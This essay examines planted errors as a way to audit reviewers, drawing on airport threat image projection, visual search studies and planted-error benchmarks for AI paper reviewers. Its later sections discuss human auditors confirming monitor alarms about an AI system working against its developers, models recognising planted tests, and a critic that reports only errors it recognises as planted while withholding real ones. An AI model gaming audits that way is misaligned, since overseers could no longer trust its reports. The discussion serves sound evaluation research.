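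The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If nearly every item is harmless, people who get this feedback mostly learn that they were right to let items through.

Attention may matter as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches for rare and common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Telling checkers to be more suspicious may do little if they miss errors because their minds wander rather than because their threshold for flagging an error is too high.

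### Fictional threats in real baggage

If people miss targets because they are rare, one remedy is to add artificial ones. The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to keep radar operators and factory inspectors efficient.

Airports now test baggage screeners with threat image projection, which many countries require. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The system records every hit and miss, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall too low.

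Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of whether these scores are meaningful, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners.

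Screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the study's average 79% chance of passing, that would mean a rise to about 85%. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier study that found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

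However, screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the fictional ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons. The same bias makes the seeding formula underestimate the number of errors that remain. One reason may be that screeners can sometimes tell when an image is computer-made. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of these images, and according to Buser and colleagues about a third looked unrealistic. The real items were also planted, as part of covert tests, so this comparison doesn't show how screeners would do against actual smugglers.

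It also takes many planted threats to measure one person. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*).

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. In the first half-year of the study, a screener had to see 93 fictional threats for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, which the researchers consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, required 357. By the last half-year, these numbers had roughly doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728.

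The numbers rose because rising average scores left little difference between good and very good screeners. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. The airport had a library of about 1,000 images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images faster once the average score nears 90%.

### Do planted targets improve detection of real ones?

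Planted errors can measure reviewers' performance without improving it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that didn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But a higher detection rate could come from either greater sensitivity or a lower threshold for rejecting bags. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell these apart at the airport they studied, because the system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or similar items.

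Laboratory studies can count false alarms, but their results conflict. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one remedy, inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, helped people find more rare targets. It also led them to raise more false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

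Becker and colleagues found that extra targets with feedback can help people find more of the ordinary ones without many more false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. In one version, they saw 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In the other, they also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. These came either in one block, with a T in half of them, or scattered among the rest, with a T in all of them. Both arrangements increased the share of Ts that students found in the original 250 displays, while false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. The students seem to have become better at telling displays with a T from those without, but false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate this sensitivity properly.

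In their second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared among the planted targets. Students found a letter more often when the researchers planted it more often. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding an O, which is a serious limitation of planting targets.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that planted targets helped by teaching people what to look for. People looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted more often, but the planted targets didn't make them inspect more of the display before giving up. In a fourth experiment, people still improved without feedback, but only at finding the letter planted more often.

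These results seem to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback makes the low-prevalence effect worse. The likely explanation is that feedback on every item reminds people how rare targets are, while feedback on only the planted targets makes targets seem common.

Planted targets were also far more common in these experiments, at 50 in 300 displays (one in six), than at Buser's airport, where about one bag in 34 had one. A simpler remedy than planting is double screening, in which two people check each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening*, a 2016 study of mammogram reading, found that planted cases, or catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

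### Planted errors for people who audit AI

The same problem arises when people watch for rare misbehaviour by AI systems. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes safety arrangements in which automated filters watch an AI system that may be working against its developers, and people confirm the alarms before anyone takes a step with serious downsides. AISI expects that an auditor might see "a stream of data which is nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive. It asks researchers to explore remedies, and adds that auditors will often be unfamiliar with the code they are checking.

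Filters raise the share of harmful actions that checkers see, but perhaps not enough. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. About one in 110 flagged actions is then harmful. That is close to the 1% target rate at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets.

Adding one planted case for every 33 real ones would raise the share of harmful cases to nearly 4%. Judging by Becker's results, this would mostly help auditors find the same kinds of harm as those planted. An auditor who regularly catches planted backdoors may get better at noticing backdoors but not falsified test results. Becker and colleagues raise the same problem for airports, where threats vary too much for planted items to cover them all. However, they think varied examples of a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items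 in that category.

Results from visual search may also not carry over to reading code. A screener who looks directly at a gun will usually recognise it, but a reviewer can read a faulty line several times and still think it correct.

An audit of people who review AI output should also include sound answers, so that reviewers can't score well by objecting to everything. Some airports can do this because their systems show complete stored images of bags, including harmless ones. This is harder with AI output because someone must first establish that the answers are sound. That may be feasible for a short program with thorough tests, but it is much less feasible for a long safety report.

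### What planting errors costs

The most obvious drawback of planting errors is the time it takes reviewers. Inspecting one more X-ray image takes little time, but the contractors who reviewed code for the CriticGPT experiments typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. At that pace, one reviewer would need 83 hours to review 100 planted bugs, roughly the number initially needed to measure an airport screener with a reliability of 0.7. If planted bugs made up 2.9% of the work, that reviewer would have to complete nearly 3,500 reviews to encounter 100 of them, which would take well over a year of full-time work. Code reviewers may differ from one another more than screeners do, in which case fewer bugs would be enough. Still, planted errors are better suited to measuring a whole team than to judging individuals.

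Planted errors can also end up in the released product. If reviewers catch 75% of 200 planted bugs, the other 50 will remain unless someone checks the record of what was planted and removes them. It is safest to plant errors in a copy that nobody will release. If reviewers' judgements are used to train a model, the planted answers also have to stay out of the training data, because a reviewer who misses a planted flaw in effect teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable.

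Planted errors can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no fictional item. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects so that screeners keep expecting real threats. A person auditing an AI's program who has just learned that a suspicious line was planted might similarly approve the rest without reading it. Having the auditor review the original version from the start, as screeners do with the bag, would help.

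Planting errors also involves deceiving people, and reviewers who discover this may resent the wasted work or start to treat every oddity as a test. But reviewers can be told part of the truth. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the system was monitoring them, but not which bags contained fictional items. In the 1998 peer-review trial, one group of reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the number of faults found did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 221 reports across five groups, the trial could easily have missed a small difference, but it gives little reason to think that secrecy helps much.

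The people whose work is altered also have an interest. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), a trial with trainee doctors, researchers asked the original authors for permission before planting ten errors in each of five published papers.

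## Does finding planted errors predict finding real ones?

People use scores on planted errors either to rank reviewers or to estimate what share of natural errors they catch. People who rank reviewers this way expect those who catch more planted errors to catch more natural ones too, which is enough for choosing between two critics. Estimating how many errors remain by seeding requires a rate, so a reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors is expected to catch about 70% of natural ones. Airport screeners' scores worked fairly well as a ranking but badly as a rate. For AI reviewers, the few direct comparisons support the ranking only weakly, and the rate depends so much on who chose the errors that a single figure isn't very informative.

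### One small edit to a sound experiment

For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues tested whether models can tell a sound machine-learning experiment from one that can't support its claim. They produced each flawed experiment in three steps:

1. A language model takes one experiment from a paper that a leading conference had picked for a talk or a spotlight. It lists the data, procedure, measurements and controls, and marks anything the paper doesn't state as unspecified.
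2. The model turns the list into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long.
3. It plans one flaw, then edits the proposal to introduce it. The typical edit changes 2% of the text.

In a practice example for human validators, the edited design chooses its settings by trying them on the test data, which inflates its accuracy.

Several model checkers vote on whether the list matches the paper and whether the proposal matches the list. Further checks confirm that the edit departs from the paper, changes the experiment someone would run, can be detected without the paper, and isn't given away by odd wording. Anything that fails gets one repair, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. They also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858. People with graduate-level training in machine learning then reviewed 210 pairs. From their verdicts, the researchers estimate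 that 86% of the pairs are valid, meaning the flaw is real and makes the design clearly worse.

A model compares the two designs twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the sounder one both times. A model that always picked the first design would be right half the time if each pair were shown once, but it scores zero under this rule. Random guessing scores 25%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if the pairs it declined count as errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On another 871 pairs, nearly half of the total, it was right in only one order.

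When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the sound one. That would resemble the harm that wrong worked solutions did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, a preference for whichever design comes first would produce the same pattern.

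Models often identified the flaw but treated it as acceptable. One chose a design that leaked a little of the answer into training because the design disclosed the leak. Another called leaving failures out of a win rate a red flag, then praised the same choice when the designs appeared in the other order. Models also treated extra detail as rigour and common practice as proof of soundness.

When models scored each design separately from 0 to 100, all of them did worse than on single paired presentations, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best, but it scored the sound design higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Getting a pair right when comparing the designs only weakly predicted getting the same pair right when scoring them separately, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.26. Chance lowers such correlations, but this is still a discouraging first result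 for the third premise, because the flaws were identical and only the format changed.

### Errors planted in whole papers

Other benchmarks plant errors in full papers. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error that undermines one of its claims, and models must identify and locate the error. The benchmark doesn't guarantee that every error is valid. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a test that breaks the link between evidence and conclusions in nearly 150 papers, then checks whether AI-written reviews reflect the change. PaperAudit-Bench plants errors in long machine-learning papers and includes a 14-billion-parameter model to detect them.

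Scores depend largely on which errors are planted. *FLAWS* reports that errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder for models to identify than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models caught nearly all planted citations to the wrong court case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in court opinions.

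Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models had caught almost everything in an easier first set, so he made these harder, partly by deleting important sentences. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that nobody caught were all deletions, such as a removed statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A different mix of insertions and deletions would have given a different score, and Litvak says nobody knows which mix matches real papers.

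In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent preprints. The PaperAudit-Bench detector caught fewer than 3% of them, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. A detector built for one set of planted errors can therefore miss nearly all the errors in another.

A test with recorded errors can also check whether the reviewer identified the error correctly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that research on oversight methods has mostly measured whether a judge reaches the right verdict. A judge who rejects a bad proof for a bad reason may fail on the next one. They assembled five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, code, and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed solutions. Some flaws came from models' attempts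 at hard questions, while experts or prompted models wrote others on purpose. One part contains arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong. A critic that only learned to sound suspicious would do well on the verdicts but often fail to identify the actual errors.

### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a set of natural errors collected from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. SPOT includes an error only if the original authors had acknowledged it and a reader could see it in the paper itself. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers; 59 of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

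The best of the ten models Son and colleagues first tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Its precision was 6.1%, but *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that this figure counts every report outside the list as false, so it doesn't measure what share of o3's criticisms were true. Son and colleagues thought genuine unlisted errors were highly unlikely, which seems optimistic. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, although they considered only 86 substantive.

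The ranking of models on SPOT depends on the kind of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images and under 5% of the equation errors. Duplicated images made up 27 of the 91 errors. A benchmark that plants errors only by editing text would not reveal o3's failure to find them.

The newest results, from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), cover only the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, PAT, found 89.7% using the same model, but it divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, but they graded more leniently, and o3's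 score covered errors of every kind.

PAT can also search the web, where the withdrawal notices are public, so the notices may have helped it with some papers. This is an argument for planting errors, because, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out, a reviewing system can't look up an error that someone has just invented. The system could still find the original paper and compare the two versions.

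A more serious limit is that somebody had already noticed every error in SPOT, as with the natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiments. Trials on unpublished work avoid this. Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, and it reviewed over 4,700 submissions. Among authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at the theory conference STOC and 35.4% at the machine-learning conference ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. AI reviewers do catch natural errors that the authors missed, but we don't know how many they overlooked in the same papers.

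### What scientists made of AI reviews

Experts can also judge each criticism of a real paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could read the papers' data files and code.

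| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more false objections than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider the cap a handicap for the models, but it may have helped them in the last column, since a reviewer limited to five points will probably leave out trivial ones.

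Human reviews were a poor list of a paper's flaws. A second human reviewer made only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer made 27.1%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched none made by any human, yet the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct. A good reviewer can miss most of another reviewer's points, so recall against human reviews is an unreliable measure of a reviewer's quality.

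The scientists' comments also reveal faults that a count of planted errors wouldn't show. Their most common complaint was that the models didn't know what is normal in a field. One model criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN routinely keep internal. Another frequent complaint was that the models said a paper lacked something it contained. A test that rewards reviewers for spotting deleted sentences, but never penalises them for reporting gaps that don't exist, could make that fault worse.

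### The same reviewers on both kinds of error

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the ranking directly. They ran six models in OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper passage by passage. One test measured how many planted errors each model caught in papers from eight fields. The other used real conference papers and measured how often a model made more comments on a weak paper than on a strong one, with quality judged by citations, awards and review scores.

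| Model | Planted errors caught | Weak paper got more comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.1% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% | 60% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 52.6% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.4% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 61% |

GPT-5.5 leads on both tests, but the order of the other models changes. The rank correlation is 0.54, and six models in random order would reach that about 15% of the time. The second test is also only a rough measure of finding natural errors, because conferences reject many papers that are correct but uninteresting.

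DeepSeek's results suggest caution about tuning a critic on planted errors. With one simple prompt, it caught 31.0% of them and commented more on the weak paper 80% of the time. With OpenAIReview, it caught 55.8% of the planted errors but commented more on the weak paper only 60% of the time. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since 80% was the best result among the six models with the simple prompt.

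Results for one model across several studies show that a single rate means little. The last row comes from PeerReview Bench, which Kim and colleagues built from their experts' ratings. It takes the human criticisms that experts endorsed and measures how many of them a model also makes.

| Test of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kind of error | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics preprints, one-sentence prompt | Planted | 11.9% |
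| Astrophysics preprints, detailed prompt | Planted | 37.3% |
| Psychology papers | Planted | 42% |
| Mathematics and computer science proofs | Natural | 55.2% |
| *Nature*-family papers, up to five criticisms | Natural | 13.9% |

The differences among planted errors and among natural errors are larger than any consistent difference between the two kinds. The tests differ in field, prompt and grading, so we can't tell from them which kind is harder to find. But they show that a planted-error score can't be assumed to hold in a new setting unless someone has checked it there.

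*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false academic citations, is a closer match. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the false citations made by altering entries but only 66% of those generated by a language model. An auditor who used the 85% rate to estimate how many model-generated false citations a document contained would get a number about 22% too low. *HALLMARK* describes its artificial citations as useful for diagnosis, but says it is untested whether they are equivalent to real ones.

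One workable compromise is to measure recall on planted errors and precision on real ones. The checker in *To Err Is Human* caught 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes (its recall), and people confirmed 83.2% of its reports on 60 real papers (its precision). The recall figure may not hold for real mistakes, but if it does, the papers contained about 438 mistakes and the checker missed about 175 of them.

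### Artificial bugs are too tidy

Software engineers have long faced a version of this problem, because they often judge a set of tests by the artificial bugs it catches. An artificial bug can be convincing without being typical of real bugs. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which people judged faulty programs written by students and by language models. They mistook 164 of the 196 model-written programs for human work, and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the students'.

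The artificial bugs seemed plausible because they were neat. Over two-thirds were wrong conditions or mistakes at the boundary of a range, such as stopping one item too early, and each program usually had one clear misconception. Students' errors were messier, and 28.3% of their programs didn't fit any of the named categories. Asking people whether a planted error looks real is a weak check, because they may find a textbook mistake more convincing than a genuine one.

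*RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where models' errors clustered densely into recurring types and people's errors were more scattered. This is a problem for using model-made errors to test how well a critic checks human work. It may matter less when the critic will review another model's work, because that model's natural errors could be just as repetitive.

Even planted errors that closely match real ones in content may not be enough, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained models on copies of the models' own multiplication mistakes.

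### Errors that survive training

The strongest objection to the third premise is that natural errors change with training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on human feedback removes the errors reviewers catch, leaving those they tend to miss. Planted errors don't go through this selection unless someone deliberately filters them the same way.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones, and training removes exactly the errors they catch.

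| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 35% |

An auditor who keeps planting errors in the original mix will still measure a catch rate of 74%. The reviewers, who are no worse than before, now find nine natural errors, so the auditor concludes that about three remain, when 17 do. Real training is less exact than this example, but it has the same kind of effect.

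The objection is also that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that people make, which reviewers won't think to look for, and that some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to evaluate at all. Planting errors from a list of human mistakes would cover neither problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 230 publications and records, reaches a related conclusion about scientific publishing: fixed tests can overestimate AI reviewers once authors can observe and adapt to them.

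One answer is to adapt planted errors to get past the current reviewers, since training can select for real errors in much the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that a "red team" hide errors in a collection of research papers while a "blue team" tries to catch them with AI help. Contractors did something similar for CriticGPT when they revised bugs until an existing critic missed them, and Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover learned to produce such errors automatically.

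This works well in subjects such as grade-school mathematics, where someone can prove that the planted error is an error. In research design, harder planted flaws are also more likely to be disputed, as the human checks of *Tampered ML* show. The table groups the human-reviewed pairs by how many of three leading models chose correctly in both orders.

| Leading models that were right | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
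|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 93% |
| Two | 47 | 94% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
| None | 79 | 66% |

People rejected or doubted about a third of the flaws that all three models had missed. They usually agreed that the edit had changed the method, but thought the new version was a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. So a planter who selects for errors that strong reviewers miss will get some excellent ones, but also many changes that aren't errors, and telling them apart takes expert judgement, which was scarce to begin with.

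Adaptive planting is therefore better at exposing weak reviewers than at certifying strong ones. Reviewers who miss an undisputed error designed to fool them have a real weakness, but catching every such error doesn't prove they are strong, because the planter may have failed to come up with the mistakes a more capable system would make.

### Recognising a planted test

Scores on planted errors can also mislead if the reviewer detects that the errors were planted. Ebadian and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design in a pair contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one. Both models became more accurate on 896 difficult pairs, and naming the type of flaw helped even more. A model that infers that an error was planted might get a similar boost, and its score would then overstate how well it reviews ordinary work.

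Careless details can reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". Models can also identify who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice, so an error that fools human judges may still look artificial to a model. Statistical checks can rule out only the clues that someone thought to measure. *HALLMARK* compared artificial and real examples of nine types of false citation by title length, number of authors and year, and found differences in three of the types.

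When errors are planted in published papers, a model that remembers the original could also spot the altered passage without understanding why it is wrong. Some models in *Tampered ML* claimed to remember the original paper, but they remembered it wrongly and chose the flawed design as the authentic one. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the problem by using preprints posted after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

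These clues would matter more if a critic had goals that favoured letting errors through. It could report every error it recognised as planted, withhold the rest, and still get excellent audit scores. Auditors could detect this by comparing its catch rate on planted errors with its catch rate on natural errors that experts had found but never published, as long as the two kinds were about equally hard to find.
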